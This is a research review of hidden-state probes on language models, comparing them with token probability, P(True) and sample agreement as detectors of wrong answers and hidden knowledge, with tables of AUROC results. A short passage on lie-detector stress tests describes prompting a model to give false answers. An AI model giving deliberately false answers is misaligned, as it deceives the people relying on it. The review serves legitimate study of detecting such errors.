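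The probe scores highest in every row, but its lead varies a lot. On TriviaQA, it leads by 0.10 with Mistral and only 0.04 with Llama. With Mistral, taking the minimum over the exact answer instead of the whole response raised the token score from 0.63 to 0.75, so choosing the right tokens helped more than switching to a probe.

The large gap on WinoBias may come partly from the questions. A model that follows stereotypes is right when a sentence fits the stereotype and wrong when it doesn't, and it may be equally confident in both cases. A trained probe could learn which sentences go against the stereotype. Token probability isn't trained on correctness labels, so it can't learn this pattern. A text classifier trained on the same labels might learn it without using hidden states.

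The advantage a probe gains from training often doesn't carry over to new data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. The probes rarely had a higher AUROC than the best token score on the same dataset, even though most of their AUROCs were above 0.5, which on its own could suggest a general truth signal. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. Even these results overstate how well the probes transfer, because the scoring rule counted a reversed ranking as a success, so that an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. Someone using the probe on unlabelled data wouldn't know that its ranking was reversed.

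Results for code are less favourable to probes even without a change of dataset. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared several attempts at the same programming problem, so recognising hard problems couldn't raise a method's score. For DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, the probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy and 0.798 for the probability the model gave to the program after masking it. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and the program's log probability scored 0.703.

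The DiffuCoder comparison includes only 19 problems, too few for a difference of 0.004 to mean anything. Miglani and colleagues also chose which layer to report by its test score, which favours the probe. The probe could still add something despite the similar scores. If the probe and token entropy make different mistakes, combining them could beat either alone, but the comparison doesn't test this.

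The probe could distinguish working programs from copies with one small change, such as "<" in place of "<=", with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two sets of problems, so it wasn't responding only to programming style. Hidden states can therefore contain information about correctness and still offer no advantage over the model's confidence.

### Is there a correctness signal apart from confidence?

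Kumaran and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that hidden states contain information missing from token probability. They predicted whether Gemma would endorse its own trivia answers. Token probability alone had an AUROC of 0.668, and adding Gemma's stated confidence raised this to 0.832. The best combination of predictors without hidden states, which included whether the answer was right, reached 0.908, compared with 0.986 for the hidden state after the answer. Among wrong answers alone, token probability was no better than chance (0.481), the best combination scored 0.715, and the hidden state scored 0.958.

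But this result is about Gemma's judgement of its own answers. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with how strongly Gemma preferred "yes" to "no" when asked whether its answer was correct, and only 0.21 with the answer's log probability. Asking Gemma that question could therefore provide most of what this probe adds.

One of their tests does concern the truth, namely whether Gemma's new answer was right after it changed a wrong one. On these 856 answers, the output signals together had an AUROC of 0.475, below both the hidden state (0.614) and the simple features of the wording discussed earlier. The hidden state's lead was larger in Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.774 to 0.568 across all the wrong answers. This suggests that the hidden states contain some information, missing from the model's stated confidence, about whether it can find the right answer.

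Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate the two signals directly. They used sparse autoencoders, the method behind the features for known and unknown names, on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each multiple-choice question, they computed the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options. They called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and dropped the rest. Then they made two comparisons:

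- A feature that was more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right answers marked uncertainty.
- A feature that was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right answers marked incorrectness.

In Llama, 700 features marked only uncertainty, 255 marked only incorrectness and 102 marked both. The 255 incorrectness features predicted errors little better than chance. They should have predicted errors well if hidden states had a strong correctness signal apart from confidence. Just three of the features that marked both reached an AUROC of 0.787, still below the 0.805 of output entropy.

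Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. But their results suggest that the two overlap a great deal for error detection, since the useful features were the ones tied to uncertainty. The evidence against a separate correctness signal is fairly weak. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the 255 features may have been flukes. Only 7.5% of the 255 kept their label when the answers were split at the median entropy instead. A probe can also combine many faint signals across the hidden state, and Li and colleagues' gains on multiple-choice questions suggest that such signals exist.

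Information beyond the output probabilities would matter most for errors that the model makes confidently. Cheang and colleagues' probes were somewhat better than chance at detecting errors that depend strongly on the subject of the question, while token probability was no better than chance.

### Is the probe reading likelihood?

A more sceptical explanation is that probes detect the probability the model assigns to a text. True text is usually more likely than false text, so a likelihood detector would pass many truth tests. It would also add little to the output probabilities.

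Marks and Tegmark tested this with their statements about cities and Spanish words. Truth correlated with log probability at 0.85 and 0.95 in the plain versions, and negatively in the negated ones. They also built a dataset of text that makes no factual claims and ends with either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on plain statements about Spanish words, but did worse than chance on data where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. Probes trained on true and false statements, including negations, did much better on that data, so they must have used something besides likelihood.

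One of Marks and Tegmark's results complicates this. When they shifted LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states along the likelihood direction, the model's verdicts on false statements moved 70% of the way towards its verdicts on true ones. The best truth direction moved them 85% of the way. Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain why the likelihood direction affected the verdicts so strongly when it classified truth so poorly.

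von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, reversed the relationship in another way. They showed the model a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by examples of questions answered wrongly. The model then gave a higher probability to a false answer than to the true one. A probe that read only likelihood would have an AUROC near 0 on these answers.

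None of the earlier probes did that badly with Llama 3.3 70B, but their scores ranged from 0.399 to 1.000. The training data explains much of the difference. Two probes trained on true and false statements with negations scored 0.982 and 1.000. The lowest-scoring probe was trained on the same true statements placed after instructions to be either honest or dishonest, so its training data didn't contrast true text with false text.

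A perfect score on this test doesn't mean that a probe reads truth, either. The probe that scored 1.000 had an AUROC of only 0.105 on a test of obedience. In that test, the instruction might be to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, with a choice between 13 in round brackets and 11 in square ones. The probe usually gave a higher score to the wrong sum in the correct brackets.

All these tests also use facts the model gets right. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions the model answered correctly when it wasn't playing a role. When a model has learned a falsehood, both its belief and its probabilities may favour the wrong answer, and a probe that passes a likelihood test could still follow that belief rather than the truth.

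### When a probe is worth adding

The gain depends mostly on what the probe has to compete with and on whether the new data resembles its training data.

| Condition | What the probe adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline lacks token probabilities and sample agreement | Much | Li and colleagues measured gains of 0.22 to 0.26 on multiple choice |
| The baseline is a single token score, and the training and test questions come from the same dataset | Often much | Orgad and colleagues found leads of 0.04 to 0.33 |
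| The goal is to predict the model's verdict on its own answer | Much | Kumaran and colleagues reached 0.986, against 0.908 without hidden states |
| The baseline combines all output-side information and still makes many mistakes | A little | Li and colleagues measured gains of 0.03 to 0.06, or 0.04 for Llama with its full response |
| The baseline is already close to perfect | Almost nothing | Li and colleagues measured gains of 0.002 to 0.004 |
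| The task is to rank several programs for the same problem | No consistent lead over confidence | Miglani and colleagues found one narrow lead and one deficit |
| The new data requires different skills from the training data | Rarely anything | Orgad and colleagues found that token scores usually did as well |
| Several finished samples are available, and the probe reads only early reasoning | Nothing measurable | *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested this on decisions to withhold answers |

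## Why do probes sometimes pick the right answer when the model usually gives a wrong one?

A model may give the same wrong answer to a question 29 times out of 30, and a probe on its hidden states may still score the one right answer highest. Results like this are the best evidence that a probe can be more accurate than the model's output. They don't show that it is more accurate than the model's beliefs, because the answer a model gives most often isn't always the one it endorses when asked.

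There are at least four possible explanations. The model may believe the right answer but rarely produce it. Its output may be miscalibrated. The probe and the output may each be right about different questions. Or the probe may have learned from its labels what right answers tend to look like.

### Choosing among thirty samples

For each question, Orgad and colleagues also selected the answer with the highest probe score from the 30 they had sampled. One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once, but Blaenavon got the highest probe score.

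They then grouped the questions by the pattern among the 30 answers. The table gives the accuracy of four ways of choosing an answer, for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. Greedy decoding means always taking the most probable next token.

| Pattern among the 30 answers | Greedy | Random sample | Most common answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
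| Mostly the same wrong answer, but right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, including the right one | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| All questions | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |

In the three middle patterns, the probe beats greedy decoding by 33 to 46 points. But identifying these patterns requires knowing how often the right answer came up, which nobody knows without the answer key. Choosing the most common answer scores 0% in the second row by definition. In the first row, where the most common answer is nearly always right, the probe does 10 points worse. Over all questions, the probe beats the most common answer by 4 points, and for the other three models on TriviaQA the difference ranges from −3 to +2 points. On maths, the gain is 13 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct and zero for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

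Recognising questions with one dominant wrong answer would help show when to overrule the most common answer. The probes that predict the pattern among the samples do this poorly on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67 across the four models. It was higher on WinoBias (0.79 to 0.90) and maths (0.69 to 0.91), so the difficulty may be specific to recalling facts.

The random baseline also makes the second row look more impressive than it is. Drawing one of the 30 answers about the Welsh town at random gives Blaenavon one time in 30, but choosing at random between the two towns gives it half the time. A probe with no information about which answer is right, but which gave every copy of an answer roughly the same score, would in effect be choosing at random between the towns. On WinoBias, where questions usually have two candidate answers, the probes picked the right one in 54% to 70%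 of the cases with a dominant wrong answer.

Evenly split questions are a better test, because neither kind of random choice should do much better than 50%. The probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 78% on TriviaQA, and the probes for the other three models reached 54% to 66%. On maths questions with a dominant wrong answer, the Mistral-7B-Instruct probe reached 82%. So in some settings the hidden states contain information that isn't in the answer frequencies.

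### Answers that the probe ranks first and the model never gives

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a measurement. It pairs each right answer to a question with each wrong one, and defines the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This is a within-question AUROC, except that ties count as failures. A model has hidden knowledge if a score that uses its hidden states gives a clearly higher average share than any score that uses only its output probabilities.

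The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, whose answers are hard to guess. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and another language model graded them. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the answer in the key, so the researchers added it by hand. They compared a linear probe with the model's probability for the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

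The probe scored higher than all three for every model and type of question. On average, its score was 40% higher than the best of the three, which is like a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Right? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
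|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer BMW, and when asked, it endorses BMW and Volvo alike. Only the probe ranks both right answers highest. But all the probe's scores are below 0.5, so a detector that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected them all.

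"Volvo Buses" never appeared among the 1,000 samples. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of never appearing in that many samples, so the model was very unlikely to produce it. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never given it. When Gekhman and colleagues also required the answer's probability to be below 1% and no correct answer, in any wording, to appear in the samples, 7.2% of questions remained.

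This knowledge is hard to use because a selector can pick the right answer only if it is among the candidates. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time, the most common answer 22.0%, and the probe's top choice 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. When the researchers added the right answer to lists that lacked it, the probe reached 32.0%.

A probe that ranks most pairs of answers correctly can still pick a wrong answer as its top choice. If a right answer has a 0.9 probability of outscoring each wrong one, and there are 20 wrong ones, it outscores them all only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), assuming the comparisons are independent.

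### A true belief that sampling hides

Suppose a model's most common answer to each of 100 questions is wrong. When asked to judge the candidate answers, it endorses only the right one on 60 questions and only the wrong one on the other 40. A probe that read only the model's belief would pick the right answer on 60 questions, while choosing the most common answer would get none right. The probe would score 60 percentage points higher using no information that the model couldn't give when asked.

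The results in *Inside-Out* partly fit this explanation. P(True) did better than both measures of answer probability for every model and question type, so the models could recognise some right answers that they were unlikely to produce. For Llama in particular, the probe's advantage over P(True) was much smaller than its advantage over answer probability.

Larger models also recognise more than they recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club). It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original text up to the point where the fact appears, and as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and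 Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly.

The gap between encoding a fact and recalling it is clearest when questions are asked in reverse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When given four options, the models did at least as well on reverse questions, and often better. Reasoning first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models designed for reasoning had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts that a model hadn't encoded.

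Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out knowledge that seems hidden. Picking one of four options is easier than judging one answer by itself, since the model can eliminate the other options. Still, a wrong answer to a direct question is weak evidence that the model believes it.

In their selection experiments, Orgad and colleagues compared the probe's choices with greedy, random and most common answers, and Gekhman and colleagues also included the most probable answer. Neither group reports the most useful comparison, which is how often the model would have been right if it had judged each candidate and returned the one with the highest P(True). If this method did as well as the probe, hidden belief would be enough to explain the gains.

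### A misplaced threshold

A model's activations can also encode the right answer all the way to the output, even when the model gives the wrong one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it hadn't seen in training.

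The model's own output also contained most of this information. The margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", had an AUROC of 0.887. But the margin was positive for every conclusion. For example, if valid conclusions had margins near 4 and invalid ones near 2, a model that says "yes" to anything above 0 would accept them all, while a threshold of 3 would separate them perfectly.

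Moving the threshold to about 2.9 raised the accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins on zero. In Qwen3-8B, the margin reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added little.

This kind of miscalibration can't explain the selection results. Both selection and the knowledge measure in *Inside-Out* depend only on the order of the answers, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order.

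An error that differs from one answer to the next could change their ranking. Answer probability is biased towards short answers with few alternative wordings, which may be partly why "BMW" beat "Volvo Buses". P(True) avoids much of this problem by judging a finished answer. But when most answers get nearly the maximum score, P(True) can't separate them, and the measure counts each tie as a failure.

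Villuri and colleagues also found a case where the output had lost more of the information. They described two or three moves by an ant on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone didn't reveal whether it was true. The margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a gap that changing the margin's decision threshold couldn't close. On paths of four to six moves, both were close to chance, as expected if the model couldn't follow the path.

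### Right about different questions

Even a probe with higher accuracy overall will be wrong on some questions that the model gets right. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compares probes with the probabilities that models give to answers, and divides the disagreements into three classes:

- In confabulation, the model's output is uncertain while the probe is confident.
- In deception, the output confidently favours a wrong answer and the probe favours the right one. The name describes the pattern and doesn't imply an intention to deceive.
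- In heterogeneity, the probe and the output do better on different sets of questions.

In many cases the probes did better because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, though they weren't both confident and right more often. Combining the probe with the model's output sometimes improved accuracy, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked.

On the logic task, for example, Qwen3-4B was wrong on 82 of the 1,200 conclusions, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%). Over all the conclusions, the probe's accuracy was 95.0% and the model's was 93.2%, so the probe was wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model got right. The model was therefore right in more than a third of their disagreements.

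In the trivia results above, the probe likewise gained on questions with a dominant wrong answer and lost on questions with a dominant right one. The losses suggest that the probe misses some of the information in the model's output, so a selector that combined the probe's score with the frequency of each answer might do better than either alone.

### What the labels could teach

A probe also learns from thousands of labeled answers, which the model doesn't have when it answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the right option and the other to predict the model's choice. The probe for the right option was consistently more accurate than the model itself. The paper treats this as a sign that the model has the knowledge, but the probe may have learned from the labels which options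 tend to be right, as in the earlier example of a probe that gives answers about films lower scores.

Even within one question, a probe could do better by learning which kinds of answer are usually right, and Gekhman and colleagues' choice of training data affects this. They wanted a probe that could compare answers, and worried that ordinary training would teach it to recognise which questions the model knows. So they trained it only on questions that the model had answered correctly. They used the model's greedy answer as the right example and got the wrong one by sampling at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common.

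In all of these pairs, the right answer was also the model's own first choice, so the labels fit two rules equally well, "true" and "what the model would say", as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. A probe that had learned the second rule should have ranked answers much as the model's probabilities do. The probe did much better than those probabilities, so it must have picked up something else. This is perhaps the strongest argument for the hidden-knowledge interpretation.

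The probe may also have learned to give higher scores to the answer key's wording. The selection kept a greedy answer only if it exactly matched the key, so every right example used that wording, while the wrong ones could take any form. In the Volvo example, the probe scored "Volvo Buses", the answer in the key, at 0.465 and the equally correct "Volvo" at only 0.080. That is a single case, and the higher score may instead reflect the more specific name.

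This matters most for answers the model never gave, because the researchers copied those from the answer key. A good control would add the key's answers to other questions of the same type, such as the names of people who wrote other books. Those names would have the right form but be wrong for the question. If the probe still ranked the true author first, wording couldn't be the reason.

The text of a longer answer can contain enough clues to predict whether the answer is correct without using a probe. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusion of a proof instead of judging one. Under strict marking, ten features such as length, format and completeness predicted correctness for the 4-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise. The one- or two-word names in *Inside-Out*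 contain far fewer such clues.

*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of model knowledge rarely check what was in the training data. If that data did not include who a certain person married, a probe that picked the right spouse would have to be using something other than a stored fact.

### Two answers to one question in a looped model

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* separates some of these explanations by comparing attempts before they state an answer. The test uses the probe that reads the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, and excludes any attempt that states an answer within those tokens. Across questions, adding the hidden states to a baseline of token confidence and features such as proof depth raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

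The signal was clearer among attempts at the same puzzle. On 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. On all 237 such pairs, probes that hadn't trained on those puzzles scored the right attempt higher 71% of the time.

The probe seems to detect how soon the model will state an answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer first, and the probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly. In the other 52 pairs, it ranked 52% correctly, which is about chance. The probe may therefore have learned that attempts that will give an answer early tend to be wrong. It could learn this even if the model had no belief about the right answer.

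Much of the signal was also visible in the text. A simple classifier that used only the words in the question and the first 48 tokens got 75% of the same 73 pairs right. The probe's accuracy was not distinguishable from chance on school maths problems (53% of 253 pairs) or on another version of the model (57% of 102 pairs).

The paper's selection results are similar. On 32 puzzles where the four finished attempts included both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right answer 27 times. A selector based on surface features did so 24 times, and random choice would do so about 21 times.

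### Telling the explanations apart

More than one explanation can hold for the same probe. These tests would show which one matters most:

| Explanations | Test | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden belief or miscalibration | Fit a threshold to the model's own score | If this closes the gap, the problem was miscalibration |
| Hidden belief or different strengths | Combine the probe with the model's verdict on each answer | A clear gain means that the two contain different information |
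| Hidden belief or learning from labels | Ask the model to judge the answers that the probe picks | Hidden belief predicts that the model endorses them |
| Miscalibration or different strengths | Recalibrate the output, then add the probe | A further gain points to different strengths |
| Miscalibration or learning from labels | Train a classifier on the text alone with the same labels | If it matches the probe, the labels are enough |
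| Different strengths or learning from labels | Use kinds of question that the training labels don't cover | An advantage that came from the labels should disappear |

Villuri and colleagues ran the threshold test, which accounted for most of the gap on the logic task. *Cognitive Dissonance* combined probes with outputs and found gains in some cases. The most informative test of the selection results on trivia would be to ask the model about the answers the probe picked.

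Training a probe on another model's hidden states would also help explain this. If that probe picked the right answers just as often, the first model's private beliefs couldn't be the reason for the original probe's success. The self-probes and external probes of Ashuach and colleagues don't settle this because they use only the question, so they give every answer to it the same score.

### How much of "belief, not truth" survives

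A probe can clearly be more accurate than the model's most frequent answer. This rules out the simplest sceptical view, that a probe only detects which answer the model is likely to give. A sceptic could still argue that the probe detects which answer the model would endorse.

The main evidence against that version is that the probe in *Inside-Out* also beat P(True) in all 12 combinations of model and question type. If P(True) measures belief, then the probe had some information about the truth that the model's belief lacked. But the probe had an advantage, because it learned from 2,000 labelled questions while P(True) used none. By definition, hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible output-side score, and the study tested only three, one at a time. Li and colleagues found that a probe's lead shrinks considerably when compared with a detector that combines many output signals.

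These results can also be consistent with Lu's, in which probes mostly ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu kept only clear verdicts, whereas *Inside-Out* averages over all pairs, including those where P(True) is nearly the same for both answers, such as "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". A probe could outperform P(True) by ranking such pairs correctly and still agree with the model whenever its verdict is clear. Scoring the probe separately on pairs where P(True) is much higher for the wrong answer could test this.

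In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to those samples, the probe ranked it first in only about one in six cases. Some of the failures must occur because the model doesn't know the answer, and others may occur because the probe reflects the model's false beliefs.

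## Can a probe be trained to catch the errors its model believes?

A probe can be trained to catch some of the errors its model believes. It can learn from labels to recognise the kinds of question on which the model tends to be confidently wrong, and on one set of financial questions this worked better than using signals from the model's output. The results for long reasoning are less encouraging. A probe trained on whether the final answer was right missed most of the errors, including about four fifths of those where the model went wrong partway through a problem it could have solved.

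### Three ways for a long solution to fail

Reasoning models write a long chain of working, called a trace, before they answer. A wrong answer can happen because the problem was too hard, the model was unlucky, or one step ruined a good solution. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used rollouts to tell these cases apart. They cut a trace off after a given step, let the model continue from there 8 or 16 times, and counted how often it reached the right answer.

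They did this for the wrong traces of Qwen3, at 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard maths problems. Suppose the success rates after steps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 of a trace are 5/8, 3/8, 4/8, 0 and 0, where step 0 is the problem before any reasoning. The model could still have solved the problem after step 4, but not after step 6. To allow for rates that dip and recover, Subhnil and colleagues took the highest rate at the current step or any later one:

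V*(t) = max V(t′), over all t′ ≥ t.

A trace counts as unrecoverable once V* is 0.1 or less. This gives three types of failure:

- A capability gap is unrecoverable from the start.
- A one-step failure (a "PIT" in the paper) is recoverable at first but becomes unrecoverable at a later step, as in the example.
- A near miss is recoverable at every tested step, although this attempt ended in a wrong answer. The example would be a near miss if the last rate were 2/8 instead of 0.

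### What the usual probe misses

The main probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from two layers at every step. Subhnil and colleagues trained it only on whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the trace checks its work or backtracks, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was real but smaller than 0.05, the margin they had set in advance for crediting the hidden states.

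They counted an error as missed if the probe put the chance of a correct answer at 0.5 or more. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 80% |
| One-step failure | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 47% |

The miss rates depend on the cutoff. About 83% of this model's traces were right, so a calibrated probe gives most answers a score well above 0.5. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but also flag more right answers. The failure types differ even without a cutoff, since a randomly chosen one-step failure scored higher than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time.

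The probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a one-step failure than a near miss after adjusting for other factors that might explain the difference: trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the best success rate available at the start. For the smaller model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points that Subhnil and colleagues had set as the minimum for an effect.

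### A probe that reverses the order

Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on hidden states from the same two layers. The labels for right answers stayed the same. For wrong answers, the target at each tested step was the share of rollouts that succeeded. In the example above, the new probe's targets are 0.625, 0.375, 0.5, 0 and 0, while the usual probe's are all 0.

The new probe tended to give one-step failures lower scores than near misses. The chance that a one-step failure had the higher score fell from 0.76 to 0.40 for the larger model and from 0.67 to 0.36 for the smaller one. The hidden states therefore contained enough information to rank the two types in either order, and the training design determined which order the probe learned.

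The labels may not be the whole explanation, because the two probes also differed in which steps could exchange information, how much weight each step received and how long training lasted. Subhnil and colleagues didn't train the original design on the new labels, which would have isolated the labels' effect. They think the labels are responsible because a near miss still has some successful rollouts at its last tested step, while a one-step failure has almost none. A probe that learns to predict these success rates should score near misses higher than one-step failures.

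The reversal also doesn't show that the new probe catches more one-step failures, because it only compares two kinds of wrong answer. A useful detector has to separate wrong answers from right ones, and the new probe was slightly worse at that, with an AUROC about 0.025 lower.

Finding the step at which a trace fails was harder still. A probe trained to find that step in the smaller model's traces came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time. A rule that always guessed a late step, using only the trace's length, did so 46.9% of the time. Averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two training set-ups. Noisy labels may have limited these scores, since each label came from a small number of rollouts. For about half of the traces, the hidden state saved for the last step was mistakenly taken from an earlier step, which could have weakened all the probes.

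With several finished attempts, it may be possible to tell which failures are worth retrying without using hidden states. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, identified such failures from three statistics of a model's failed attempts, without reading the text of the attempts or the model's hidden states.

### Is a one-step failure a confident error?

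After a one-step failure, nearly every continuation ends in a wrong answer, so the model may have already settled on that answer. Some continuations still reach the right answer after a near miss, so there the model is at least somewhat undecided. A probe that read the model's confidence would therefore score one-step failures higher than near misses, as the usual probe did.

But the rollouts record only whether each answer was right. Eight wrong continuations would suggest confidence only if they all gave the same answer. Subhnil and colleagues also didn't ask the model to judge its answers. The model may reject some of its one-step failures when asked, and it may firmly believe some of the errors classed as capability gaps. One could test this by asking the model for a verdict on each answer, then comparing, within each failure type, how often the probe misses errors the model endorses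 and errors it rejects.

### Do models carry a signal of their own errors?

Two other papers from 2026 report that hidden states reveal reasoning errors that a model's output doesn't flag. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on the hidden state at the last token of solutions to 100 maths problems. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five samples and 0.72 for P(True). When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.55 on wrong answers and 4.87 on right ones.

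In one example, the model had to work out how much milk a farmer's cows give in a week at 260 litres a day. It multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence at 5. The probe's estimated chance of an error was 0.93.

The headline score is probably too optimistic. Probes on the other four models tested on new problems had AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.85, with the highest for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model. On another sample of 89 problems, a last-token probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.80. Some "errors" may also be unfinished solutions, since the model could write at most 512 or 1,024 tokens. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 62% for the 7-billion-parameter version, yet its probe had the highest cross-validation score (0.977). Cut-off answers could explain both the low accuracy and the high probe score, because a last-token probe could easily detect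 a solution that stops in the middle.

The comparison with text is fairer at the first step of the reasoning, where the probe scored 0.79 and a classifier based on the words scored 0.59. But Yuan and colleagues didn't report a text classifier's score for the whole solution, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.95 could be reached from the words alone.

Comparisons within a question were also weak. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions among five attempts. In the four standard models, wrong solutions had higher average error scores, though the difference was very small in one. In the reasoning model, right solutions had higher average error scores on 14 problems, but that difference could easily have been chance. When the probe was used to choose among 12 attempts by Qwen2.5-3B, its choice was right 62% of the time, while the most common answer was right 75% of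 the time. Probes trained on maths were close to chance on ARC, a set of science questions, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.55.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted errors in them by replacing the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. Probes detected the planted errors with AUROCs above 0.98, and still scored above 0.91 on types of error left out of their training. But the same probes couldn't predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

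This result is a useful warning that detecting an error in the text is different from predicting a wrong answer, but the evidence about prediction is limited. An error counted as harmful only if the model solved the problem without it. The published counts imply 86 problems per condition, and without a planted error Qwen3-4B solved only 25 of them, or 11 in thinking mode, so there were few cases for testing the prediction. The thinking-mode responses averaged about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so a length limit may have cut them off.

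In long reasoning, it also matters when a probe reads the hidden states. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, predicted success from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one, while the model's accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. A nonlinear probe still scored 0.76 at the high setting, so part of the signal may have become harder to read rather than disappeared. A probe at this point can detect that a problem is hard, but not a slip the model will make thousands of tokens later.

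### Disbelieved errors and endorsed errors

If a signal detects only errors the model would reject when asked, asking the model might work just as well. The signal is more valuable if it also detects errors the model endorses.

Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that a probe can sometimes catch errors its model believes. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe put the probability of an error above 50%. But the model rated nearly everything highly, so a 4 may not show that it believed the solution. P(True) separated right from wrong answers to some extent, so the model did express doubts when asked in another way. The probe's AUROC among answers with a high P(True) would be more informative, but Yuan and colleagues don't report it.

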